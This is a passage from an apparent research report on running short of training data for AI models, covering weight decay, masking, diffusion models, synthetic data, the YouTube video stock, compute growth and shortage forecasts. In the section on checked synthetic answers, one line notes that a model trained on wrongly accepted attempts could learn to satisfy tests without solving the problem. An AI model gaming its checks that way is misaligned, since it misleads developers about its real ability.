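Kim and colleagues also tested the approach on Llama 3.2, an existing model with 3 billion parameters. An ensemble of eight copies, each trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but that figure is probably too high. The run on 73 billion tokens used another group's settings, and better ones might have improved its score. On 4 billion tokens, changing only the batch size, the amount of text processed between updates, raised a single copy's score from 30.6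 to 34.5 percent.

### Hiding part of the text

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with strong weight decay and added a method in which the model processes each piece of text twice, once as written and once with random tokens replaced by a blank marker. The model has to predict the next token both times. The blanks make it harder to succeed by recognizing a memorized sentence.

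The method lowered the loss in all five model sizes tested, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, trained on 100 million distinct tokens, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Between 200 and 400 million tokens, the improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct data. The method roughly doubles the compute for each training step but doesn't slow the finished model.

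The improvement on tests was uneven. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where the score rose from 45.1 to 55.3 percent. That is a change from slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 50 percent, to slightly better. The loss is better evidence because it improved each time the comparison was repeated with a new random start.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the scaling law. The Chinchilla formula in the first section adds up separate penalties for model size and data, so it implies that more data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their experiments, extra data helped large models more. Their alternative, SoftQ, puts both penalties inside one term:

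L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

N is again the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. The fit determines the other five values, including ρ, which controls how sharply a model goes from being limited by its size to being limited by its data.

When fitted to runs with up to 300 million tokens, SoftQ predicted the loss at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' results better. If the same pattern holds at a much larger scale, scarce data would hurt the largest models most, and they would also gain the most from better data.

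*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several other ways of varying the text. The model had 150 million parameters and was trained on only 75 million tokens. With ordinary training, its loss reached a minimum of 4.015 on the 16th pass through the data and then rose. Replacing 15 percent of the tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841. The best combination, which also had the model predict some texts from right to left and sometimes predict a token several places ahead, lowered it to 3.805.

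Those gains look much larger than the gain from masking, but they were measured against a weaker baseline. Chen and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of the same size on a somewhat larger dataset. Strong weight decay might have achieved much of the improvement without any changes to the text, so the savings from different methods can't simply be multiplied.

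These methods also do not delay a text shortage for long. If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a 5.17-fold saving in data delays the date they use up the effective stock by less than two years, and a 1.3-fold saving delays it by less than four months. Both estimates assume that the results of the small experiments hold for models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens.

### The dispute over diffusion models

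Ordinary language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. It generates text by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several steps. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all of them. Each pass over the data hides different tokens, so the model rarely gets the same prediction task twice.

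This should make repeated data more useful, and early experiments suggested a very large effect. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens, with up to 800 passes. They fitted the 2023 repetition formula to the diffusion models and got R* of about 500, compared with about 15 for autoregressive models. The difference is small at first but becomes very large:

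| Passes | Effective data, autoregressive | Effective data, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 U | 4.0 U |
| 16 | 10.6 U | 15.8 U |
| 100 | 16.4 U | 91 U |

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens each, counting repeats. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. Adding noise to the text or parameters of autoregressive models helped but did not close the gap.

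Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, disagree about the cause. They trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and compared their average scores on six tests:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with tokens hidden as in diffusion | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
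| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, with dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens from an autoregressive model gave it nearly all of diffusion's advantage. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, helped more than diffusion did. But the diffusion model used the default weight decay of 0.1, so we can't tell from this experiment how well it would have done with stronger regularization.

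Xu and colleagues made that comparison. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for an autoregressive model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the autoregressive model to 3.42. The two were also close at two other sizes. The usual way of measuring a diffusion model's loss gives only an upper limit, so the small remaining difference doesn't prove that autoregressive models are better. But the experiment suggests that most of diffusion's reported advantage came from comparing it with autoregressive models that had too little protection against overfitting.

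Diffusion models also need more compute to train. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small comparison with matched settings, found that the autoregressive model learned faster but overfitted earlier. An often-quoted estimate is that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss when both train on fresh data. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss more fairly and reduced this to 12.8 times. Newer designs, which generate blocks of text from left to right and use diffusion only within each block, needed 7.8 times as much compute with blocks of 32 tokens and 3 times as much with blocks of four.

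Smaller blocks make the model more like an autoregressive one, which in effect uses blocks of a single token. Shrinking the blocks may therefore remove some of the benefit on repeated data along with the extra compute. That study used only fresh data, so it didn't test this. For a developer with scarce text, strong weight decay or dropout currently looks like the better choice, since both take less compute and need no new kind of model.

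### Better datasets or better recipes?

These methods change how a model learns from a given dataset. A developer can also choose the dataset more carefully, and in small models this has mattered more. In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers took one openly published training recipe (the network's design and how its parameters change during training) and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and collections and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

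At 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved scores by the same amount as using 12 times more compute. Switching from the 2019 training recipe to the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times more compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better recipe didn't need a particular dataset to be useful.

Better data may not have contributed three times as much as better recipes to the leading models, which are trained at a much larger scale than the models in this experiment. Llama 4 Behemoth took about 5 million times as much compute. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may benefit from almost any text. Many changes to recipes are also meant to keep very large training runs from failing or to make long texts practical to process, and a small experiment barely measures those benefits.

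The choice of tests also affects the result. Most were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which favors collections of web pages written in similar language. The Pile, a collection that includes legal opinions, medical papers and computer code, produced worse results than the much smaller 2019 collection of pages linked from Reddit. A test of law or programming might have reversed that order.

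Under the compute-optimal rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so the 12-fold gain in compute corresponds to only about 3.5 times fewer training tokens. Filtering may also use up more raw text than it saves. Suppose a filter cuts the number of tokens a model needs by a factor of 3.5 but discards 85 percent of the text, as FineWeb's filtering did. Each remaining token then requires 6.7 tokens of raw text, so the developer needs almost twice as much raw text as before.

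Better filtering helps, but it selects from a limited stock, so once a developer has found the best pages, further filtering helps less. The developer can repeat the selected text to make up for the smaller quantity, but repeated text adds less than new text. According to the 2023 formula, training ten times on the best tenth of a collection gives 78 percent as much effective data as training once on the whole collection. If repeated tokens are only half as useful as new ones, as Chai and Xiong found after about ten passes in the most favorable case, the figure is 55 percent. The selected text has to be good enough to make up for that loss.

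### Text that models write

Developers could in principle expand the supply of training data with synthetic data, which a model or simulator generates. They can produce as much as their compute allows, but it is harder to produce data from which a model learns something it would not learn from the original data.

One method is to have a model rewrite existing text. It might turn a web page into questions and answers, an encyclopedia entry or a simpler explanation. This adds no facts, but the next model trains on several wordings of each fact, so memorizing one sentence is no longer enough. Rewriting is much like hiding tokens in this respect. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which producing more rewrites of each document lowered the loss on ordinary web text.

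Kim and colleagues used a model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, to generate text for a new model of the same size and design. The new model trained on this synthetic text together with the original tokens and reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. The synthetic text can't have added any new information about the world, because the first model had learned only from the same 200 million tokens. The second model probably improved because it combined what the first had learned with what it learned from the original text itself, and so behaved like a small ensemble.

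Other researchers have found that training on a model's output makes the next model worse, an effect called model collapse, and that rare material disappears first. Suppose an unusual expression makes up one in a million tokens. A generated dataset of a million tokens has about a 37 percent chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that dataset can't learn it. If that model then generates the training data for another, the expression is lost permanently, and other rare words and facts disappear in the same way. A larger sample would delay this, but a model may also produce rare things less often than they appeared in its training data.

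The danger of collapse is greatest when unchecked synthetic text replaces the original over successive generations of models. Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping the original text in the mixture, but their experiment covered only one generation, so it can't show what would happen after ten. Developers can at least keep their older collections, which contain much less AI-written text than the web does today.

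Generating answers and checking them can add information that the model didn't have, because the checks show which answers are right. The developer gives a model a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a programming task with automatic tests, and has it try many times. Software then discards the wrong attempts. If each try has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 tries have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution. Training the next model on the correct solutions can make it succeed more often, which brings harder problems within reach.

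The check has to be very reliable when most attempts are wrong. Suppose again that one attempt in 100 is correct, and that the software accepts every correct attempt and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Almost half of the accepted attempts will then be wrong. A model trained on them could learn to satisfy the tests without solving the problem.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of check more directly. After each group of attempts, training makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely, and the improved model then tries again. DeepSeek's R1 is the best example of progress that depends little on the stock of human text. But reinforcement learning works most easily on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and programming. Practicing proofs won't teach a model the history of a small town or how a particular company handles complaints.

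### Video from simulators and generators

For video, a simulator can serve as the answer checker. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how objects move and then draws the result, so the information comes from equations rather than earlier footage. It also records every position, movement and force exactly, so it could provide video paired with actions, the kind of recording robot developers are most short of.

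However, simulated worlds are simpler than real ones. Cloth, liquids, crumbs and human behavior are hard to simulate accurately, and a robot that has practiced only in a tidy virtual kitchen may fail in a real one. Virtual environments also take work to build. Simulation probably works best for practicing basic movements before a model trains on a smaller number of real recordings.

A video generator can produce more varied scenes, but it can draw only on the footage it was trained on, and a model trained on its clips learns any mistakes in them. Generated clips are useful mainly when the developer has an independent way to reject bad ones or wants more examples of something the generator already does well. Synthetic images made up a large share of Cosmos 3's training data, but that share doesn't show how much they improved the model.

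Generating only the labels is often safer. OpenAI did this when it used one version of Whisper to transcribe recordings for training the next. The voices, accents and background noises were real, so model collapse could affect only the transcripts. Models can similarly write captions for real videos. This method makes unlabelled recordings useful, but it still requires a supply of them.

### Do the savings hold for video and audio?

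None of the experiments above with strong weight decay, ensembles or masked text used video or audio. The Google DeepMind experiment tested repeated passes fairly directly on images. For common subjects, ten passes over 10 billion images worked about as well as one pass over 100 billion. This is somewhat better than the 2023 formula would predict for text, where ten passes are equivalent to one pass over 7.8 times as much distinct data. The experiment tested only recognition, though, not the generation of images or video.

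Vision researchers also adopted many of these methods long ago. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that vision researchers have often trained models on the same pictures many times, cropping them, flipping them or changing their colors. V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in hidden parts of a clip, and most image and video generators are already diffusion models. Video developers already get part of the benefit, so they may gain less than language model developers from adopting the new methods for text.

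Some of these changes are unsuitable for certain recordings. A picture of a dog can be mirrored without harm, but a mirrored driving video shows traffic on the wrong side of the road, and any writing in it runs backwards. Changing the pitch of a voice may help a model recognize words but would spoil the data for a model learning to imitate the speaker.

Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm with more predictable kinds of text. Video is very predictable from one frame to the next, so it might be useful for fewer repeats than text. A model might learn what it can from a clip in a few passes and then start to memorize it. This is only an analogy, and researchers have long trained models on repeated pictures, which suggests that the effect may be weak.

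The new methods look most promising for kinds of recordings that are already scarce. At 40 tokens per second, the rate of one recent audio encoder, the 2,000 hours of telephone calls in Fisher come to 288 million tokens, close to the 200 million text tokens that Kim and colleagues used. A language with 1,000 hours of speech would have 144 million. Their results would not need to hold at a much larger scale to be useful for these collections, but they would need to carry over from text to audio.

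Compute is not much of an obstacle at this size either. One H100 processor, running at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 93 hours to train an ensemble like Kim and colleagues' best one, which has five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs less than $300. Distillation could then turn the ensemble into one smaller model.

Better training methods would help speech recognition, but only to a limited extent. Radford and colleagues estimate that halving the errors takes 16 times as much transcribed audio. At that rate, a training method equivalent to having 5.17 times as much audio would cut errors by about a third, and one equivalent to having 1.3 times as much would cut them by about 6 percent.

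## Does more computing hardware ease the shortage or bring it closer?

Some methods for training with less data, such as training an ensemble, use far more computation than ordinary training. A developer with more processors can therefore get more out of a fixed dataset. But more processors make larger training runs possible, and larger runs need more data. Under the compute-optimal rule, the amount of data grows with the square root of training compute, so a developer whose compute quadruples in a year wants twice as much data.

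Many later studies have supported this rule for text, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Image data has to grow faster than text data. Tong and colleagues found that four times the compute requires about 2.4 times as much image data.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If compute grows fivefold a year, the data requirement grows 2.2-fold a year.

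The highest estimate of training compute for a single model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Larger runs may exist, because according to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest. Under the compute-optimal rule, GPT-6 Astra would need 56 trillion tokens. It may have needed fewer, because some of its compute probably went into reinforcement learning, which needs little human data.

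The supply of chips is growing more slowly than training runs are. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 processors. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

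Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if they last longer or if the leading companies take a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their combined share could rise three- to fivefold at most. After that, their training compute could not grow much faster than the total supply. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the data requirement would grow 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.

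Companies also decide how much of their compute to use for pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI needed its processors to serve users and run experiments, and training models to reason improved them with less compute. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's processors for three months, and didn't expect one before 2027. GPT-6 Astra's total training compute is already close to 10²⁷ FLOP.

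### Larger models on the same data

The simplest way to use more compute in place of data is to train a larger model on the same dataset. Villalobos and colleagues start from a compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP and produces a model with 15 trillion parameters. They estimate that training a larger model on the same data could match the effect of up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling. Getting the full gain would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute and allow three to six more years of slowing progress before a plateau.

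The refitted loss formula from the first section shows how quickly the returns fall:

| Increase in model size and compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Compute needed for the same loss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0126 | 0.0106 | The same |
| 10 times | 0.0057 | 0.0106 | 7 times |
| 100 times | 0.0025 | 0.0106 | 25 times |
| 1,000 times | 0.0011 | 0.0106 | 46 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.0106 | 83 times |

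The first tenfold increase works fairly well, producing an equivalent gain of 7. The next hundredfold increase raises that gain only to 46, and reaching 83 would require an infinitely large model.

This calculation has no term for overfitting, so under it a larger model can never do worse. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds one. With a fixed amount of distinct data, enlarging the model then eventually does more harm through overfitting than good through added capacity. As compute grows, the best choice eventually becomes a smaller model trained for longer. None of the other formulas the paper compares has a finite best model size of this kind.

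The effect on Epoch AI's estimate depends on repetition, because the overfitting penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' formula starts only with the second pass over the data. The 300 trillion tokens already allow for repeats, so a real run would make several passes over perhaps 100 trillion distinct tokens. A model enlarged a hundredfold would then have 15 parameters for every distinct token, and with ordinary settings it would probably memorize the text.

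Kim and colleagues found that, with strong weight decay, models with 7 parameters per distinct token still beat smaller ones. Epoch AI's model would have to be almost 50 times larger to reach that ratio. But the formula that Xu and colleagues proposed implies that extra parameters help less when data is short, so the gains would level off sooner. All of these results come from small models. Even *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which fits one law to both fresh and reused data, stops at 600 million parameters, 25,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's model has before any enlargement. On this evidence, a tenfold enlargement could plausibly help, but any benefit from a thousandfold one is speculative.

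A developer can also use extra compute to train a smaller model for longer. In some settings this works about as well as enlarging the model or adding a limited amount of new data, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026).

### The compute needed for all of YouTube

For video, a developer may run out of compute before running out of footage. Solving the rule D = √(20C/6) for C gives the compute that a dataset calls for:

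C = 0.3 D²

At 22 tokens a second, YouTube comes to 194 trillion tokens, so a compute-optimal run on all of it would take

0.3 × (1.94 × 10¹⁴)² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

and produce a model with nearly 10 trillion parameters. A developer could instead choose a more practical size, such as 100 billion active parameters. The cost is then 6ND, which grows in proportion to the data instead of its square. The table compares both kinds of run with GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

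| Tokens per second | Tokens on YouTube | Compute-optimal run, FLOP | Relative to GPT-6 Astra | Run with 100 billion active parameters, FLOP | Relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ | 0.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.01 |
| 22 | 194 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 12 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.12 |
| 290 | 2.6 quadrillion | 2 × 10³⁰ | 2,100 | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 |
| 1,024 | 9 quadrillion | 2.4 × 10³¹ | 26,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 5.8 |

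A developer with GPT-6 Astra's compute would need 56 trillion tokens for compute-optimal training. YouTube would supply that many if each second of video were encoded as 6.4 tokens. At 2 tokens per second, the developer would run out of YouTube data before compute, while at 22 or more, compute would be the tighter limit.

That will change as budgets grow. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and then chip production as the first obstacles to anything larger. A run of that size needs 816 trillion tokens, or 93 for each second of video on YouTube. By 2030, data would therefore be the tighter limit if each second yielded 22 tokens, but compute would still be the limit at 290. At 1,024, a run large enough to use all of YouTube might not be possible on present designs, because the same report estimates that delays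 in moving results between chips would cap training runs somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

Filtering moves the balance back towards a data shortage. NVIDIA kept only 4 percent of its own clips for Cosmos-Predict2.5. If a developer kept the same share of YouTube, GPT-6 Astra's compute would be enough to train on all of the remaining footage at about 160 tokens per second of video. At 22 tokens per second, data would already be the tighter limit.

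Video generators have used much smaller budgets, as far as outsiders can tell. Meta reported slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP for its Movie Gen model. In a mid-2025 review, Epoch AI judged from output quality and the developers' resources that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 had probably used more. Developers of models on that scale need more compute before they need more footage, because a compute-optimal run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 6 trillion tokens. YouTube holds more than that even at 2 tokens a second, and with the 4 percent filter it would still have enough at 22 tokens a second.

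The largest data centers could complete some of these runs. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Colossus 2 would need seven months for the compute-optimal run at 22 tokens a second, and Hyperion would need about three. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the site would finish the 22-token run in about ten weeks. The compute-optimal run at 290 tokens a second would take Hyperion about 42 years.

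At H100 rental prices of $2 to $3 an hour, the run at 22 tokens a second would cost $16 billion to $24 billion. The model with 100 billion active parameters would cost $160 million to $240 million.

### Storing and processing the video

Storage is cheap in comparison. At 1 megabit a second, enough for a fairly low-resolution picture, YouTube's 8.8 trillion seconds take up

8.8 × 10¹² × 10⁶ / 8 = 1.1 × 10¹⁸ bytes

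or 1.1 exabytes. At one cent per gigabyte, the disks would cost $11 million. High-definition video at 1 GB an hour would take 2.45 exabytes and cost about $25 million. A working system also needs servers and spare copies, but even ten times these amounts would be small next to the larger training run.

Moving the files is harder for an outsider. A connection of 1 terabit a second, running continuously, would take 102 days to transfer 1.1 exabytes. Google already has the videos, so it needs only the links between its own data centers, which could be far faster. In a 2024 report, Epoch AI considered speeds of 4 to 20 petabits a second for such links to be in line with existing trends. At 4 petabits a second, the whole collection would move in under 40 minutes.

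The software then has to decode each video, turning the compressed file back into pictures. If one processor can decode 100 seconds of video every second, decoding all of YouTube would take 24 million processor-hours, or $49 million to $73 million at $2 to $3 an hour. That is negligible next to the cost of the compute-optimal run but almost a third of the cost of training the smaller model.

Strict filtering makes decoding a larger share of the total cost. Training the smaller model on 4 percent of the footage would cost only $6 million to $10 million, but a developer who inspects every clip before choosing still has to decode all the footage. It would make sense to reject many videos by title, length or thumbnail before downloading them. Reading only one frame a second saves less than it seems to, because compressed video stores most frames as changes from their neighbours.

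Encoded at 22 tokens a second and 16 bits a token, all of YouTube fits into about 390 terabytes, nearly 3,000 times less than the video files take up. The developer could then delete the originals, but would have to download everything again to use a better encoder.

Training on long videos also takes more compute than the table shows. The formula C = 6ND leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In the standard design, doubling the length of a sequence quadruples this compute. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 80 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much compute as everything else combined when the sequence reaches about 125,000 tokens. That is an hour and a half of video at 22 tokens a second, or seven minutes at 290. At the higher rate, training on an hour-long film as a single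 sequence would take about nine times as much compute as the formula gives.

Developers can cut the film into short clips, but this loses the connections between distant scenes. Newer designs may also avoid much of the extra computation. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long four models take to begin answering as their input grows. The delay grew with the square of the input's length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Epoch AI tested finished models in use, so the results give little evidence about how much computation training requires.

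### Fewer tokens for each second

Better encoders reduce every computing requirement that depends on the number of tokens. Going from 290 tokens a second to 22 cuts the compute needed to train a model of fixed size by a factor of 13. The compute-optimal budget grows with the square of the data, so it falls by a factor of about 170.

The same improvement also reduces the number of tokens in the stock. YouTube holds 46 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra's compute requires at 290 tokens a second, but only 3.5 times as many at 22 tokens a second.

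Whether the developer has lost anything depends on what the shorter encoding leaves out. If 22 tokens teach a model as much as the old 290 did, the stock is as useful as before and takes less computation to train on. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would probably have to change too, since it was derived from text and each video token would now carry more information. Hours of varied footage are therefore a safer measure of supply than tokens. But DeepSeek-OCR's errors on tightly compressed pages showed that compression has limits, and a video generator needs fine detail that a language model could do without.

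### Sparse models and cheap answers

In sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, training compute per token depends only on the active parameters, so they can train on more data with the same budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-6 Astra's compute would train a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters on 56 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per active parameter, roughly the ratio for Llama 4 Behemoth, the same compute would train a sparse model with 1.25 trillion active parameters on 125 trillion tokens.

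The need for text also grows faster in sparse models than in dense ones. According to Tong and colleagues' exponents, a hundredfold increase in compute requires 15 times as much text for a sparse model, compared with 11 times as much for a dense one.

Sparse models could also help a developer who has run out of data. Adding experts makes the model larger without greatly increasing the computation per token, so it might deliver part of the gain in Epoch AI's calculation with less compute. It is less clear how much the added experts would learn from text the model has already been trained on several times.

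The cost of serving users adds to the demand for data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Villalobos and colleagues write the total compute for training and answering as

6ND + 2NI

where I is the number of tokens that the model generates for users. Once I is more than three times D, answering costs more than training did. OpenAI reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. If a single model trained on 15 trillion tokens had produced all of them, it would have passed that point within a year. A company in this position has good reason to overtrain.

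Villalobos and colleagues looked for the most profitable combination of model size and data, assuming that customers buy more when a model is better or cheaper. When demand responded only weakly to price, the best choice was close to compute-optimal. When demand was more sensitive to price, the best choice was about fivefold overtraining. When demand responded more strongly to both price and quality, overtraining rose with compute and reached about a hundredfold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They consider fivefold a reasonable assumption. A developer following it would use up 300 trillion tokens with a run of 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is only about six times GPT-6 Astra's compute and a fifth of what the compute-optimal rule implies.

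The pressure to reduce the computing needed for each answer is probably increasing. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for generated tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Serving that demand also takes processors away from pretraining, which slows the growth in data needs. These two effects push data needs in opposite directions, and companies don't publish enough about how they divide their chips to show which is larger.

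Once data runs short, a developer can no longer keep a model small and cheap to run by training it on more new text. Extra compute has to go into more passes over the existing data or into a larger model, which costs more to run for every answer. Distilling the large model into a smaller one for customers could avoid part of that cost, as it did for Kim and colleagues' ensemble.

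## How long would video and audio postpone a shortage, and why do forecasts differ?

The growth of computing power determines how fast developers use up their data, and therefore how long a new source of data would postpone a shortage. Datasets have grown by a roughly constant factor each year. If they double every year, doubling the stock of data postpones a shortage by only one year.

A dataset that has D tokens today and grows g-fold a year reaches a stock of S tokens after ln(S/D)/ln g years. If the stock is k times larger, the difference is

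delay = ln k / ln g

The starting size and the original stock cancel out, which makes the delay much less uncertain than the date of the shortage itself. The main uncertainty is the growth rate. Villalobos and colleagues project 2.4-fold growth a year. Fourfold growth in compute implies twofold growth in data under the compute-optimal rule. Growth would slow to 1.6-fold if training compute grew only as fast as chip sales. The table gives the delay in years:

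| Yearly growth of datasets | Basis | Stock doubles | Stock triples | Stock grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 2-fold | Compute grows fourfold a year | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 2.4-fold | Villalobos and colleagues | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 2.7-fold | *AI in 2030* | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 3.7-fold | Epoch AI's database of models since 2010 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

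Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private text from closed platforms and messaging apps could raise the stock to 3 quadrillion tokens and delay a shortage by about a year and a half. The formula gives 1.3 years if the indexed web holds 1 quadrillion tokens, near the upper end of their range, and 2 years if it holds their central estimate of 510 trillion.

Better training methods would lengthen all of these delays. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. If model size and data shrank equally, the data needed for the same performance would fall 1.6-fold a year. Effective demand for data would then grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and tripling the stock would delay a shortage by 2.6 years instead of 1.3. But nobody knows how much of the fall in compute comes from using less data.

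### If a video token is worth a tenth of a text token

These delays assume that a token of video is as useful as a token of text. If it is worth only a fraction w as much, then

k = 1 + w × (video tokens / text tokens)

Suppose there are two image and video tokens for every text token. If each is worth as much as a text token, they triple the stock and delay a shortage by 15 months, assuming data use grows 2.4-fold a year. If each is worth only a tenth as much, they multiply the stock by 1.2 and delay a shortage by two and a half months. With nine such tokens for every text token, the stock grows tenfold at full value but only 1.9-fold at a tenth of the value, and the delay falls from 2.6 years to about nine months.

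The developer would still have to process every token. In the first case, it would train on three times as many tokens, using three times the compute for a model of the same size, to get the benefit of 20 percent more text. Even a tenth may be too generous for language ability, since the experiments so far found that video helped very little or not at all.

Transcribing speech avoids this problem, but all the speech on YouTube would add at most 6 percent to the text on the indexed web, enough to postpone a shortage by about three weeks.

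Developers of video models can also postpone a shortage by discarding less footage. NVIDIA's pipelines kept 30 percent of clips in one version and 4 percent in the next. Keeping 30 percent instead of 4 would make the usable stock 7.5 times larger. For a developer whose collection doubles every year, that stock would last 2.9 years longer, if the extra footage were good enough to train on.

### Two forecasts from 2024

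Epoch AI published two analyses in 2024 that seem to disagree about video. In one, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video were "not large enough to prevent a data bottleneck". In the other, a report on the limits to larger training runs, Epoch AI expected other media to "plausibly" triple the available data. It estimated that the data available by 2030 would allow training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

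The first analysis found much more video than the second. Its estimates of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video total nearly four times the second's 440 trillion. The two nearly agree on text, with 510 and 500 trillion tokens.

They differ more in how fast they expect datasets to grow. The scaling report assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which doubles the need for data. The table starts from the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3 in April 2024 and shows when datasets would reach each stock at the two growth rates:

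| Stock | Tokens | 2.4-fold growth | 2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 500 trillion | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Text, images and video in the scaling report | 940 trillion | January 2029 | April 2030 |
| Three times the text | 1,500 trillion | July 2029 | December 2030 |
| Text, images and video in Villalobos and colleagues | 2,160 trillion | December 2029 | June 2031 |

With each analysis's own stock and growth rate, Villalobos and colleagues' data would last until December 2029 and the scaling report's until April 2030, only four months later. The scaling report assumes that discarding four fifths of the data and making five passes over the rest cancel out. Villalobos and colleagues' adjustment is less favourable and would make their date about seven months earlier, but the gap would still be under a year.

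The conclusions seem to differ mainly because the two studies addressed different questions. Villalobos and colleagues asked whether human data could sustain growth beyond the decade, so a delay from 2028 to late 2029 hardly mattered. The scaling report examined whether fourfold growth in compute could continue until 2030. On its assumptions, text would run out in 2029, so an extra year of data would be roughly enough. Villalobos and colleagues also thought developers would probably overcome the shortage through synthetic data, transfer learning and more efficient training.

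Even with audio included, the scaling report's own central figures imply that the data would only about double, not triple. At the report's growth rate, doubling the data would postpone a shortage by one year, while tripling it would postpone one by 1.6 years.

### Why the 2030 range is so wide

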